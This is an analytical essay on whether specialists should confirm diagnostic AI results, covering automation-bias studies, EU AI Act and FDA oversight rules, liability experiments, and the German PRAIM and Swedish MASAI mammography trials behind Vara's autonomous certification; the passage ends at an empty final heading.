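In the JAMA paper *Will Autonomous AI Exceed AI-Aided Physicians as the Best Medical Care?* (August 2026), Emanuel, Baker-Butler and colleagues argue against specialist confirmation. They say that once AI is consistently better than physicians at a task, a physician who corrects it is likely to make the results worse.

*Fostering human learning is crucial for boosting human–AI synergy* (2025) cites a meta-analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues of 106 experiments from 74 studies, inside and outside medicine. It reports that, on average, humans and AI together did worse than the better of the two alone. The combination did better when the human was stronger and worse when the AI was. The formula predicts this, since a small *e* leaves little to correct. *Human-AI teaming in healthcare* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) reached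 a similar conclusion from 52 clinical studies.

Emanuel and colleagues also cite a trial in which GPT-4 alone had a median score of 92% for diagnostic reasoning, while physicians who could use it scored 76%. The trial is weak evidence about confirmation because nobody asked the physicians to review GPT-4's answers. They solved the cases themselves and could consult it as they liked, and some may not have known how to prompt it effectively.

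Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2026) closed most of the gap in a later trial, *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, by changing the procedure. They gave 70 physicians a version of GPT-4 that analysed each case independently, then set out where it and the physician agreed and disagreed.

| | Average score |
|---|---|
| Physicians with conventional resources | 75% |
| Physicians who answered first, then saw the AI's analysis | 82% |
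| Physicians who saw the AI's analysis first | 85% |
| AI alone | 87% |

The abstract gives 90% for the AI alone, which seems to be the rounded median. By either figure, the AI's lead over the assisted physicians could be due to chance. The trial therefore does not support the claim that physicians worsen the AI's performance, but it also does not show that they improved on it.

Other studies support combining physicians with AI. UCSF CODEX's *Human-AI collaboratives improve DxEx* describes a study where a clinician and a language model together were more accurate than either alone. This can happen when the two make different mistakes and there is some way to tell which is right. The pathologists who read the throat biopsies also did better than the AI. Emanuel and colleagues themselves make an exception for radiology, where AI alone has not reliably beaten physicians, according to epocrates'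 *Will AI alone best physician-AI collaboration?* (2026).

The language models in most of these comparisons are now old, and newer ones have a smaller *e*. Semafor's *AI outperforms doctors in ER diagnoses* (2026) reports that an OpenAI model was right or nearly right in 67% of emergency cases, compared with 55% for physicians. Better models strengthen the argument against confirmation, unless doctors also learn to overrule them less often. But epocrates points out that Emanuel and colleagues rely on superseded models for their own case, while dismissing an unfavourable meta-analysis because most of its studies used older versions of ChatGPT. Two of the four also have a commercial interest in care without doctors. Medical Economics' *When will human physicians start dragging down AI in health care?* (2026) reports that Neal Khosla runs an AI clinic company and that Vinod Khosla has invested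 in it and in OpenAI.

The head of the American Medical Association, John Whyte, replied in Axios' *Doctors argue their role in the age of AI* (2026) that physicians "have to be in the loop", and doubted that anyone with chest pain would want a language model to treat them. His argument is about what patients want and doesn't address the accuracy claim. In *Insights from Sumant Ranji, MD*, the physician Sumant Ranji makes the better objection that a higher score on a diagnostic task need not mean healthier patients. He cites a randomised trial in Kenyan clinics, where an AI system improved the records of diagnoses and treatment plans but had no effect on how often treatment failed. The same objection applies to confirmation, because the reader experiments measure whether specialists change the AI's answers, not whether the changes help patients.

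### Fewer errors can do more harm

The formula weights every error equally, but a missed cancer usually does more harm than a false alarm. For example, an AI might miss ten cancers and raise 40 false alarms in 1,000 cases. Reviewer A is good at dismissing false alarms, and Reviewer B is good at finding missed cancers. In the last row, each missed cancer counts as ten times as harmful as a false alarm.

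| | AI alone | With Reviewer A | With Reviewer B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missed cancers | 10 | 13 | 4 |
| False alarms | 40 | 27 | 56 |
| All errors | 50 | 40 | 60 |
| Weighted harm | 140 | 157 | 96 |

Reviewer A corrects two of the AI's misses and 28 of its false alarms, but rejects five cancers that the AI had found and adds 15 false alarms. The result is ten fewer errors overall but three more missed cancers, so the harm rises even though the error rate falls. Reviewer B makes the results less accurate but safer.

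Real specialists often resemble Reviewer A. The pathologists corrected all of the AI's false cancer diagnoses but left 40% of its missed cancers uncorrected. A flag gives the specialist one place to check. When the AI finds nothing, they have to search the whole image, and the eye-tracking experiment suggests that they search less. This is a problem because finding missed disease is the main safety argument for having a doctor read every case, and because misses that specialists accept become wrong labels in the retraining data.

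The weight of ten is an example, and the appropriate weight varies with the disease. A false diagnosis of pulmonary embolism can put a patient on blood thinners, which can cause serious bleeding. Hospitals therefore need to measure *c* and *o* separately for misses and false alarms before deciding whether confirmation is worthwhile.

### Losing the skill to check

*c* may also fall over time if doctors lose the ability to find disease without help. Emanuel and colleagues cite evidence of this from colonoscopy, where software marks possible growths on the video while the doctor examines the bowel.

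*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (2025), by Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, compared colonoscopies performed without AI at four Polish centres in the three months before and the three months after the centres introduced it at the end of 2021. The share that found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, fell from 28.4% (226 of 795) to 22.4% (145 of 648). The 95% confidence interval for the drop is 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points. Each of the 19 doctors had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

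Omer Ahmad, a gastroenterologist who wrote the accompanying commentary, took the result as a warning about the unnoticed loss of basic skills. Others were more doubtful. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI in London, noted that the number of colonoscopies had risen from 795 to 1,382, so the doctors may have been overworked. Three months is also a short time to lose a skill built over many years.

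The study did not randomly assign doctors to work with or without AI, so it cannot separate these explanations. The detection rate in examinations with AI was 25.3%, below the 28.4% from before the software arrived. If dependence on AI were the only cause, doctors' results with it should not have been worse than their old results without it. More work or a different mix of patients would explain both this drop and the one in examinations without AI. The study justifies a longer trial with a control group, but it is not enough to conclude that AI has made these doctors worse.

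Trainees may never acquire the skill in the first place. *Human–AI interaction and collaboration in radiology* warns that when software moves an urgent scan to the top of the list, the trainee learns from the alert that something is wrong and loses the chance to find it unprompted.

### Reading first

Pesapane, in *What should we teach radiology residents now that the algorithm reads too?* (2026), says the easiest way for doctors to avoid anchoring on the AI's answer is to commit to their own first. But in the trial by Everett and colleagues, physicians who answered first scored three points lower than those who saw the AI's analysis first, a difference that could be due to chance. They did significantly worse, by 8.9%, on the final diagnosis and next steps.

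One reason may be that the AI anchored on the physicians' answers. In the group where physicians answered first, the AI received their answers along with the case, so its second opinion was not independent. In a sample of 58 cases, the AI's list included all three of the physician's diagnoses 48% of the time in that group, compared with 3% in the other. The obvious fix is to withhold the physician's answers from the AI until both have finished, but this trial did not test that.

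A doctor who reads the images first must still decide how to use the AI's result. In the mammography experiment by Taib and colleagues, readers working without AI found 71% of the cancers that Lunit missed. A screening programme could preserve those detections by letting the AI add findings but never remove one the reader had already marked. This would cause more false alarms, because the readers' specificity on the difficult healthy cases was only 21% without AI. Researchers quoted in AuntMinnie's *AI helps radiologists focus on lesions more than entire breast on mammo* (2025) are testing whether radiologists should see the AI result immediately or only on request.

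### Showing when the AI is unsure

Dratsch has suggested displaying how probable each AI output is, according to RSNA's *AI Bias May Impair Accuracy*, but that may not be enough. The AI's confidence score was low for all six cancers it missed in the throat biopsies, yet the less experienced pathologists still followed its wrong answers. On low-confidence slides, AI did not improve the pathologists' agreement with the reference standard. Bellahsen-Harrar and colleagues suggest a pop-up warning for such cases.

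A system presented at the Radiological Society of North America's meeting in December 2026 sorts mammograms into three zones: reliable positive, reliable negative and uncertain. In the uncertain zone, radiologists should ignore the AI and rely on their own judgement. Hall (2026) reports in *Can an Emerging AI Framework Reduce Potential Automation Bias* that average sensitivity was 95% with this system, 73.3% with standard AI and 61.7% without AI.

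The gain of more than 20 points over standard AI is the largest measured effect of any remedy here, but there are reasons for caution. The differences in specificity and AUC were not statistically significant, and Manisha Bahl, one of the researchers, says larger reader studies are needed. The test set must also have contained an unusually high share of cancers, because about a third of the mammograms that radiologists cleared without AI showed cancer, whereas almost every mammogram cleared in real screening is normal. And the system helps only if the AI has low confidence in the cases it gets wrong. If it confidently placed a cancer in the reliable negative zone, radiologists would have even more reason not to look for it.

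A second AI can warn physicians without relying on the first one's confidence. Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*. They gave 72 physicians six cases with recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1 and planted serious errors in three of the recommendations. One randomly chosen group also saw ChatGPT's general accuracy and, for each case, a traffic light based on ratings from three other language models. That group scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the group that saw only the recommendations (confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

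This remedy is the best tested of those compared here, because the trial was randomised and the errors were known. But the physicians saw both parts of the warning together, so the result does not show whether the traffic light alone would work. Language models may also make the same mistakes as each other, so three of them could give a wrong diagnosis a green light.

Explanations have been less effective. *Human–AI interaction and collaboration in radiology* describes a randomised study in which biased AI predictions lowered clinicians' accuracy by 9.1 to 11.3 percentage points. Adding explanations did not reduce the harm. Many imaging products use coloured maps to show what influenced a result, but these often highlight the wrong area. A radiologist who sees a bright patch over healthy tissue may become more confident in a false alarm.

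### Training doctors on AI errors

Nearly everyone recommends training as a remedy, but it has the weakest evidence. The 20-hour course did not stop physicians from following errors planted in ChatGPT's output. In the throat study, the less experienced pathologists ignored the confidence scores despite having a tutorial and a written guide. In the 2023 mammography experiment, giving radiologists different information beforehand to shape their attitude to AI had no significant effect on their errors.

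General warnings may fail because a doctor still doesn't know which result to doubt. Practice on a product's own mistakes might work better. A department could collect cancers that its software had missed, mix them with ordinary cases and show radiologists the correct answers after they had read the set. To test whether this helps, researchers would have to assign the training at random and then compare how well trained and untrained radiologists catch new AI errors. They would also have to count how often each group overruled correct results, because radiologists who have just seen many AI mistakes may doubt the software too often.

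## European and American law: who must confirm an AI result

Neither the EU's AI Act nor American device law has a general rule that a specialist must confirm every AI result. A duty to confirm usually comes from the device's approved use, a law on one kind of examination, professional rules, or hospital policy. As a matter of hospital policy, for example, the Mayo Clinic has imaging specialists check the outlines drawn by some of its algorithms but not others. Even if a hospital finds that its specialists correct few of the AI's errors, it may still be required to have them check.

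### Human oversight under the AI Act

The AI Act classifies most diagnostic AI as high-risk. In *MDCG 2025-6* (2025), the EU's Medical Device Coordination Group and AI Board explain that a medical device is high-risk if an outside body has to certify it before sale, which covers all devices in class IIa and above. Most devices in the lowest class are not high-risk, and neither is software that a hospital builds for its own use under the EU's device rules.

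Article 14 of the Act, in the European Commission's consolidated text, requires manufacturers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Those people must be able to understand what the system can and cannot do, interpret its output, override it and stop it. The manufacturer of a mammography algorithm, for example, could explain the score and say which X-ray machines the algorithm works poorly on. A radiologist could delete a mark the software made, and the department could switch the software off.

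The Article also mentions automation bias by name. Manufacturers must enable overseers "to remain aware" that they may rely too much on the output. But it sets no limit on how often overseers may follow wrong advice. A manufacturer might argue that a warning in the manual is enough, although general warnings have done little to reduce doctors' over-reliance in experiments.

None of this requires a doctor to read every case. Article 14 requires people to confirm individual results only when a system identifies someone remotely from biometric data, such as their face. At least two competent people must then normally verify the match before anyone acts on it. There is no similar rule for diagnoses, where the form of oversight depends on the system's risks, its autonomy and where it is used. For software that clears normal chest X-rays, oversight could consist of auditing a sample and suspending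 the software if the audit finds too many misses.

Oversight can even mean preventing people from intervening. MDCG gives the example of a highly autonomous surgical device, which should not let a human interrupt a critical part of an operation if the interruption would put the patient at risk.

Hospitals have their own duties under Article 26 of the European Commission's text. They must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. They must monitor the system, report serious incidents, and suspend its use if they have reason to think it presents a risk. They must also keep the system's automatic logs for at least six months. Article 26 does not require these logs to show whether a doctor agreed with a result, so a hospital could comply and still have no feedback to give the developer.

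The hospital decides how to organise the work, but Article 26 requires it to follow the manufacturer's instructions for use, as accepted by the certifying body. Whether European law requires someone to confirm each case therefore depends largely on those instructions. If they require a radiologist to review every image, a hospital that lets the software report alone breaches Article 26. If they allow autonomous reporting, the Article does not require a reader.

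### When the European duties begin

The high-risk duties do not yet apply to medical devices. They were due to start on 2 August 2027, but the *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), published online by the Future of Life Institute, moved the date to 2 August 2028. The amending regulation entered into force on 27 July 2026 and left the wording of Articles 14 and 26 unchanged. Until 2028, hospitals' main duty under this part of the law is to support their staff's "AI literacy", though under the amended version they need not guarantee any particular level of it.

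If a device is on the market before August 2028, the Act applies to it only once its design changes significantly. Systems intended for use by public authorities, which may include many public hospitals, have a separate deadline of 2 August 2030. A private clinic could therefore use an algorithm bought in 2027 for years without these oversight duties, while a hospital that bought a redesigned version in 2029 would have them from the first day.

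MedTech Europe (2026), the device makers' trade association, had asked for a larger change, under which AI requirements would reach its members only through the existing device regulations. The European Parliament proposed a version of this. Health Action International's *Medical AI at Risk* (2026) objected that devices would keep the label "high-risk" but lose the obligations that give it meaning. The final law kept medical devices under the AI Act.

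These duties could still change. The amended Act requires the European Commission to specify, by August 2027, where device law already protects patients equally well, and to limit the overlapping requirements there. This power covers the manufacturer's duties in Article 14 but not the hospital's in Article 26. Taylor Wessing's *AI-enabled medical devices and IVDs confirmed as high-risk* describes a Commission proposal from December 2025 that would make the device regulations the main framework and apply the AI Act to devices only to a limited extent. If it passes, it could change the hospital's duties too.

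### How an FDA clearance fixes the reader's role

In the United States, the reader's role depends largely on the device's intended use. A manufacturer states what its software is for and who will use it, then tests it for that use, and the FDA authorises it for that use.

Transpara, the mammography software that flagged many cancers radiologists had missed in Sweden, is a typical example. Its FDA indications describe a concurrent reading aid, meaning physicians look at its marks and scores while they interpret the mammogram. Under those indications, nobody should base decisions about a patient's care solely on its analysis. The manufacturer therefore cannot sell it in the United States as a substitute for the radiologist without a new authorisation, and would also need different evidence, because a study of radiologists using the software does not measure how the software performs alone.

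The label contains little about how carefully the physician must look. A radiologist who glances at the mammogram and accepts every mark has formally used Transpara as an aid, just as one who studies the image for a minute has.

The intended use also binds the manufacturer more than the doctor. The FDA regulates products and generally leaves medical practice to the states, so a doctor may use a device in ways its label does not cover. A hospital that let an assistive chest X-ray tool report alone would mainly risk malpractice claims, action by state medical boards and insurers refusing to pay.

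The Mammography Quality Standards Act of 1992 requires a qualified physician to interpret every mammogram, whatever an AI device's label says. Some states have started to write rules about AI itself. Since September 2025, Texas has let health practitioners use AI for diagnosis if they tell the patient and review the records it creates, following standards set by the state's medical board. The FDA does not object in principle to results that no specialist has confirmed. In 2018 it authorised software that detects diabetic eye disease in photographs without an eye doctor reading them.

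### Software whose reasoning a doctor can check

Some diagnostic software needs no FDA authorisation because a doctor can check its reasoning. Congress created this exemption in 2016, and the agency explains it in the FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026). According to the full text, which is transcribed in Innolitics' *2026 FDA Guidance* (2026), software is exempt only if it meets four conditions:

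1. It does not analyse medical images, signals from laboratory tests, or patterns such as a heart tracing.
2. It works with medical information, such as symptoms, test results and clinical guidelines.
3. It supports or gives recommendations to a health professional and does not replace or direct their judgement.
4. It enables the professional to review the basis for each recommendation independently, so that they need not rely primarily on the software.

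The first condition rules out every image-reading algorithm, however well it explains its output. The guidance gives the example of software that takes a radiologist's written findings and proposes a summary with a specific diagnosis for the doctor to revise. The FDA does not intend to enforce device rules against this software, but if it also analyses the image to produce the findings, the FDA will oversee it as a device.

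To meet the fourth condition, the FDA recommends that manufacturers describe in plain language how the algorithm works, what data it was developed on and how well it performed in clinical studies. The software should also flag missing or unusual data for the patient. A doctor could then see, for example, that a recommendation assumed normal kidney function because nobody had entered a test result.

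A program can lose the exemption if it informs urgent decisions. One that predicts a patient's long-term risk of heart disease may go unregulated in practice, but one that predicts a heart attack in the next 24 hours remains under FDA oversight. According to the guidance, a doctor in a hurry is unlikely to have time to check the result, and automation bias gets worse under time pressure. As the National Law Review observes, the FDA could consider decisions in many areas of health care time-critical, so developers can't always predict whether their programs will be exempt.

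The FDA's logic here is sensible but incomplete. The agency considers whether a doctor *could* check the recommendation, but nobody has to find out whether doctors do. Users may never open an exempt program's explanations, even if they are excellent. Because the FDA doesn't review exempt programs, the doctor's check may be the only one they get.

### Who answers for a wrong result

Courts have decided very few claims about diagnostic AI. *Understanding Liability Risk from Using Health Care Artificial Intelligence Tools* (Mello and Guha, 2024) identified 51 American decisions about physical injuries linked to software, but these include cases about non-AI software and software used outside medicine. One of the closer precedents, *Lowe v. Cerner* (2022), concerned a program for entering medical orders. A patient suffered brain damage after surgery, and his family blamed the program's default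 settings for delaying the monitoring of his oxygen level. A federal appeals court revived their claim against the software company even though a clinician had entered the order. The case suggests that a clinician's involvement does not automatically clear the manufacturer of liability, but it involved neither AI nor diagnosis.

Without AI cases to follow, American courts would apply ordinary malpractice law and decide whether the doctor acted as a reasonably competent colleague would have. The doctor who signs a report is legally responsible for it, and a hospital is usually responsible for the doctors it employs. A patient can also sue the manufacturer over a defective product. The manufacturer will then argue that it warned the doctor on the label not to rely on the software alone.

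Experiments with mock jurors give some idea of how such claims might go. In *Randomized Study of the Impact of AI on Perceived Legal Liability for Radiologists*, Bernstein, Sheppard and colleagues (2025) gave 1,334 American adults a short account of a lawsuit against a radiologist who had missed a brain bleed or a lung cancer in a patient who was then harmed. The researchers randomly varied whether the radiologist had used AI and what the AI had found. The table shows the share of participants who sided with the patient.

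| | Brain bleed | Lung cancer |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 56.3% | 65.2% |
| AI also missed it | 50.0% | 63.5% |
| AI found it, radiologist rejected the result | 72.9% | 78.7% |

The radiologist was clearly worst off after rejecting a correct AI result. Accepting a wrong all-clear from the AI gave little or no protection, and the small differences from the "no AI" group could be due to chance.

Knowing the AI's error rate made participants more favorable to the radiologist, at least in the brain bleed case. When they learned how often the AI's all-clears were wrong, the share siding with the patient fell from 50.0% to 34.0%. They were also more forgiving of a radiologist who rejected a flag if they knew how many of the AI's flags were false alarms. Without that figure, a radiologist who rejects dozens of false flags a week can look careless, because the jury hears only about the one that was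 correct.

These participants read a summary online, heard no expert witnesses and did not deliberate, so the percentages probably predict verdicts poorly. The comparison between groups is more useful, because everyone given a case about the same disease judged the same mistake. The study tested only missed disease, so it cannot show how jurors would treat a doctor who accepted a false alarm and ordered an unnecessary biopsy.

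In an earlier experiment on treatment decisions, reported in *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?* (2021), Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer had 2,000 American adults judge a physician who accepted or rejected an AI's advice and then harmed the patient. Accepting the AI's advice to give standard care reduced the physician's perceived liability. Rejecting an unusual recommendation and giving standard care instead brought no similar protection. In both experiments, jurors gave doctors little reason to overrule the AI.

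That incentive can harm patients. In the earlier example of 1,000 patients, the algorithm correctly flagged 40 and wrongly flagged 95. A radiologist who accepted every flag for fear of a lawsuit would never face the claim that jurors punished most, but would send 95 healthy people for further tests and give the developer 95 wrong labels.

If a physician's disagreement with the AI is recorded, a patient's lawyer can probably find it, because lawyers can usually obtain the medical record. Some radiologists expressed this fear at the European Congress of Radiology. A written reason such as "nipple shadow, unchanged since 2023" should be easier to defend than a click on "disagree" alone, though no experiment seems to have tested whether it helps. American law protects some material that hospitals collect for peer review or patient safety from use in lawsuits. A hospital could try to keep its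 feedback for developers within that protection, but the AI's original flag would probably remain available as part of the patient's record.

European patients will soon have a stronger claim against manufacturers. The EU's new Product Liability Directive expressly covers software, including AI, and applies to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. The patient must prove that a defective product caused the harm, but not that the manufacturer was careless. The manufacturer remains fully liable to the patient even if another person's mistake contributed to the harm, so a company that sold a defective algorithm would still be liable if a radiologist had signed off on the result. But a missed cancer is not proof of a defect, since every algorithm misses some. National malpractice law still determines whether the radiologist is also liable.

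### A signature without time to check

Critics of human oversight argue that it can protect the institution better than the patient. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish (2019) calls a person who takes the blame for a system they had little control over a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car designed to absorb the force of a crash. A radiologist fits this description if they have to approve AI reports too quickly to read the images, or without knowing where the algorithm is weak.

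The objection applies beyond medicine. Green (2022), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, reviewed 41 such policies and concluded that people are mostly unable to do what the policies expect of them. Green also worries that the promise of oversight makes it easier to adopt bad algorithms. The economist Johannes Walter, quoted in IAPP's *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs*, complains that too many people see oversight as "a panacea".

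The essay *The EU AI Act looks to implement human oversight* says there is no evidence that oversight works. That is too strong for diagnosis, because the pathologists who read throat biopsies caught 60% of the cancers the AI had missed. But they had time to examine every slide, and critics argue that many doctors at work won't have that time.

One reply is that the law already requires more than a signature. Article 26 requires overseers to have authority and "necessary support", and a radiologist without time to look at the image seems to have neither. At Northwestern, radiologists with AI drafts needed an average of about 160 seconds per X-ray report, or roughly 22 reports an hour. A hospital that scheduled 60 an hour would struggle to argue that it supported careful checking. But the Article sets no minimum time, and no authority can enforce it for medical devices until August 2028.

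European data protection law restricts decisions based solely on automated processing, which is another argument against token checks. In the *SCHUFA* case (2023), the EU's Court of Justice held that a company's automated credit score could count as such a decision if a lender drew strongly on it. By analogy, a diagnosis might legally count as automated even if a doctor had clicked "accept". No court appears to have applied this reasoning to diagnostic AI, and a diagnosis may not be a "decision" in the same sense.

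Measuring whether oversight works would answer the critics more directly. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) contrasts simple checklists with costly experiments that test whether oversight is effective. A checklist can confirm that an override button exists and that staff attended a course, while an experiment can show whether anyone uses the button when the AI is wrong.

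A hospital could run a small version of this test with archived cases, so that no patient is at risk. Suppose each radiologist reads a set that includes 20 known AI errors, and one radiologist catches 12. That is 60%, but the 95% confidence interval is about 36% to 81%, too wide to judge one person's performance well. If ten radiologists together caught 120 of 200, the department would have a far more precise estimate of its overall rate. The radiologists would have to read at their normal speed, because results at 22 reports an hour would be a poor guide to performance at 60.

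## German breast screening: letting AI report normal mammograms alone

On 2 September 2026, the Berlin company Vara announced European certification for software that can report a screening mammogram as normal without a radiologist reading it. Vara says the software is the first breast AI in the world with this approval. When the software clears a mammogram, no specialist confirms the result, and the developer gets no physician feedback on it. Vara gathered its main evidence in Germany, where the national screening programme still requires two doctors to read every mammogram.

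### Two doctors for every mammogram

German women aged 50 to 75 can have a screening mammogram every 24 months. The Federal Joint Committee (G-BA), which decides what statutory health insurance covers, sets the rules. Under its *Richtlinie des Gemeinsamen Bundesausschusses über die Früherkennung von Krebserkrankungen* (2026), two doctors read each mammogram without knowing each other's result. If they disagree, they settle the case in a consensus conference with the doctor who runs the screening unit. Each reader normally has to assess the mammograms of at least 5,000 women a year.

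The programme also gives its readers feedback. They work through a set of test cases every year, and every six months they learn how many of their results were false positives or false negatives. The directive defines these errors by the final result of the screening case, so a cancer that both readers passed as normal is not recorded as a false negative for either.

Screening misses many cancers even when two readers check each mammogram. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* cites figures from 2011 to 2016, when the German programme detected only about 70% to 72% of cancers.

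### The PRAIM study

*Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025) reports on PRAIM, a study of Vara's software in 461,818 women at 12 German sites between July 2021 and February 2023. Some of the researchers work for Vara, which Bunk co-founded.

The software tagged the least suspicious 57% of examinations as "normal" in the radiologist's worklist. It showed nothing for the most suspicious 1.5% until the radiologist had entered a result. If that result was "unsuspicious", an alert appeared with the suspicious area marked, and the radiologist could accept or reject it. The researchers call this the safety net. The radiologist received no AI result for the other 42%.

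The alert appeared in 2,233 examinations. Radiologists accepted it in 1,077, and 204 of those women had breast cancer. Eisemann and colleagues write that these cancers would otherwise have been missed, but some might have reached the consensus conference anyway because the second radiologist had marked them. Nobody knows yet how many of the 1,156 rejected alerts were correct. Vara updated its AI models three times during the study without using study data, so the radiologists' answers played no part in those updates.

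After statistical adjustment, radiologists found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 5.7 without it, an increase of 17.6% (95% confidence interval 5.7% to 30.8%). With AI, they recalled slightly fewer women, 37.4 per 1,000 compared with 38.3. More than half of the extra cancers were ductal carcinoma in situ, abnormal cells confined to the milk ducts that may never become dangerous. The increase in invasive cancers, from 4.8 to 5.2 per 1,000, could be due to chance.

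### Radiologists who chose when to use AI

In PRAIM, the radiologists chose for each examination whether to use Vara's viewer or their usual software, so women were not assigned to AI at random. An examination counted as AI-supported if at least one of its two readers had used Vara's viewer.

Radiologists could see the "normal" tag in the worklist before they decided which software to use. Some read all the tagged examinations in Vara's viewer and then switched to their old software for the rest, partly because it could enlarge all four images at once. The group without AI therefore received more of the examinations likely to show cancer.

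| | With AI | Without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Tagged normal | 154,891 | 107,164 |
| Cancers found among these | 20 | 25 |
| Not tagged normal | 105,848 | 93,915 |
| Cancers found among these | 1,659 | 1,177 |
| Cancers per 1,000 not tagged normal | 15.7 | 12.5 |
| Cancers per 1,000, all examinations | 6.4 | 6.0 |

The unadjusted difference is only 0.4 cancers per 1,000. If each group had the same share of tagged examinations as the whole study, the rates would have been 6.9 and 5.6 per 1,000. The published adjustment also accounts for which pair of radiologists read each mammogram, and gives 6.7 and 5.7.

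This kind of adjustment removes only differences that were measured. Among the examinations not tagged normal, 3.7% in the AI group were suspicious enough for the safety net, compared with 3.3% in the other group. The AI group may therefore have started with more detectable cancers, although allowing for the reader pairs may have corrected some of this. To look for remaining bias, the researchers repeated the analysis with a placebo in place of the AI and found a difference of 0.8%. The confidence interval runs from −9.9% to 11.6%, so they could have missed a moderate bias.

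Another flaw probably made the AI look less useful than it was. Some radiologists counted as reading "without AI" had checked the worklist before switching to the old software, so they were helped slightly by already knowing that the AI had not tagged the examination as normal.

PRAIM is good evidence that ordinary screening sites can use this software without finding fewer cancers or recalling more women, but weaker evidence that the AI caused the whole 17.6% increase in cancer detection.

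### The randomised MASAI trial

The Swedish MASAI trial randomly assigned women to AI-supported screening or standard double reading. In the AI group, the Transpara software scored each mammogram for risk. One radiologist read those with a low or intermediate score, two read those with a high score, and all of them could see the software's marks. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* reports that, among 105,915 women, screening detected 6.4 cancers per 1,000 with AI and 5.0 without, and that AI reduced the radiologists' reading workload by 44.2%.

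Finding more cancers helps women only if some of those cancers would have harmed them. The trial's main measure was therefore interval cancers, which are diagnosed after a clear screening result and before the next round. In January 2026, Gommers, Hernström and colleagues reported 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity*. The confidence interval runs from 35% fewer interval cancers with AI to 18% more, so the trial does not establish the 12% reduction presented in a press release carried by ecancer. It shows only that AI-supported screening is unlikely to be much worse. The researchers had decided beforehand to accept an increase of up to 20%.

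Sensitivity rose from 73.8% to 80.5%, while specificity was 98.5% in both groups. The gain in sensitivity is hard to interpret because finding harmless cancers also raises it. If AI had found the same extra cancers at screening without preventing any interval cancers, sensitivity would still have been about 78% (6.4 out of 8.16).

MASAI is the stronger study, but it supports replacing two readers with one. A radiologist looked at every mammogram in the trial, including those with the lowest scores.

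### What the certificate covers

Vara already had a certificate for using its AI as an independent second reader, as AuntMinnieEurope had reported. According to *Vara receives world-first CE certification for autonomous AI in breast cancer screening* (2026), a company press release published by VI Partners, one of Vara's investors, the new certificate lets the AI alone report examinations it classifies as clearly normal. At least one radiologist must read every other examination. The certificate places the software in class IIb, the EU's second-highest risk class for medical devices. Constantin (2026) points out in *Vara wins world’s first CE mark for AI that clears mammograms alone* that it applies only to organised screening, so a woman with a lump still needs a radiologist.

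Vara calls PRAIM an important part of the evidence, but Constantin notes that the study tested a different workflow. Two radiologists read every mammogram in PRAIM, including the tagged ones. Eisemann and colleagues simulated autonomous reporting afterwards by treating every tagged examination as normal, whatever the radiologists had found. The detection rate stayed at 6.7 per 1,000, because only 20 of the AI group's 1,679 cancers were in tagged examinations. The recall rate fell to 32.6 per 1,000, 15% below the rate in the group without AI.

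The simulation kept two readers for all the other examinations, whereas the certificate requires only one. PRAIM therefore cannot show how many cancers a programme would miss if it let AI report normal mammograms alone and also dropped the second reader for the rest. Vara may have given the certifying body other data, but outsiders may never see them, because European rules require manufacturers to publish a summary of safety and clinical performance only for implants and class III devices.

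### Cancers in "normal" mammograms

Across both groups in PRAIM, radiologists found 45 cancers in 262,055 examinations tagged normal, or about one in 5,800. An autonomous system would have missed those 45 cancers, which were 1.6% of all the cancers found. By comparison, *Artificial Intelligence as a Triage Partner in Breast Cancer Screening* (Yao and Chae, 2026) describes a Norwegian study of a different product, in which sending only high-risk scans to a radiologist would have cut reading by about 70% and missed 2.7% of the cancers found at screening.

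The true number of cancers in the tagged examinations must be higher than 45, because radiologists miss cancers too. They may also have looked less carefully at mammograms that the AI had called normal. Their median reading time was 16 seconds for a tagged examination and 30 seconds for one without an AI result. They found one cancer in every 7,700 tagged examinations with AI, compared with one in every 4,300 without it. The difference could be chance, given so few cancers, but automation bias would produce the same pattern. The published results also exclude cancers diagnosed after screening, which the researchers plan to count after two to three years of follow-up.

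Reading these examinations also caused many false alarms. In the AI group, radiologists recalled 1,905 women whose mammograms the AI had tagged as normal, and 20 of them had cancer. By the error formula from the reader experiments, the radiologists added far more errors than they corrected. The formula cannot determine whether finding 20 cancers justifies 1,885 unnecessary recalls.

### Why Germany does not yet allow it

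A CE mark lets Vara sell the product in the EU, but it does not change the rules of a screening programme. The German directive requires two doctors to read each mammogram, so a site cannot use AI alone or in place of the second reader. G-BA's *Beschlussentwurf des Gemeinsamen Bundesausschusses über eine Änderung der Krebsfrüherkennungs-Richtlinie (KFE-RL)* (2026), a draft amendment prepared for a decision in October 2026, would lower the starting age from 50 to 45 but keep the two-doctor rule.

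Any change would probably have to go through radiation protection law first. In a G-BA statement (2025), the committee's impartial members said they expected the environment ministry, which is responsible for radiation protection, to consider using AI in double reading. If a preliminary review is favourable, a scientific assessment would follow.

German medical opinion is moving in Vara's favour. According to a clinical guideline quoted by DocCheck, replacing some human reading with AI could reduce the work of double reading with results at least as good. The health insurer AOK (2025) reports that QuaMaDi, a breast diagnosis scheme outside the screening programme, has allowed AI to do the second reading since July 2025. A further obstacle is that AI mammography still has no clear route to reimbursement in routine German care, according to AuntMinnieEurope's *Röko 2026* (2026).

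The programme would also have to rethink its minimum of 5,000 women per reader. If AI cleared 57% of examinations, a doctor who now reads 8,000 a year would be left with about 3,500, too few to meet the requirement. A far higher share of these would show cancer, so the doctor might learn more from each examination.

Vara's chief executive, Jonas Muff, doesn't expect programmes to adopt autonomous reporting immediately. He argues that guideline writers had nothing to consider until a certified product existed.

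### How a site returns to full human reading

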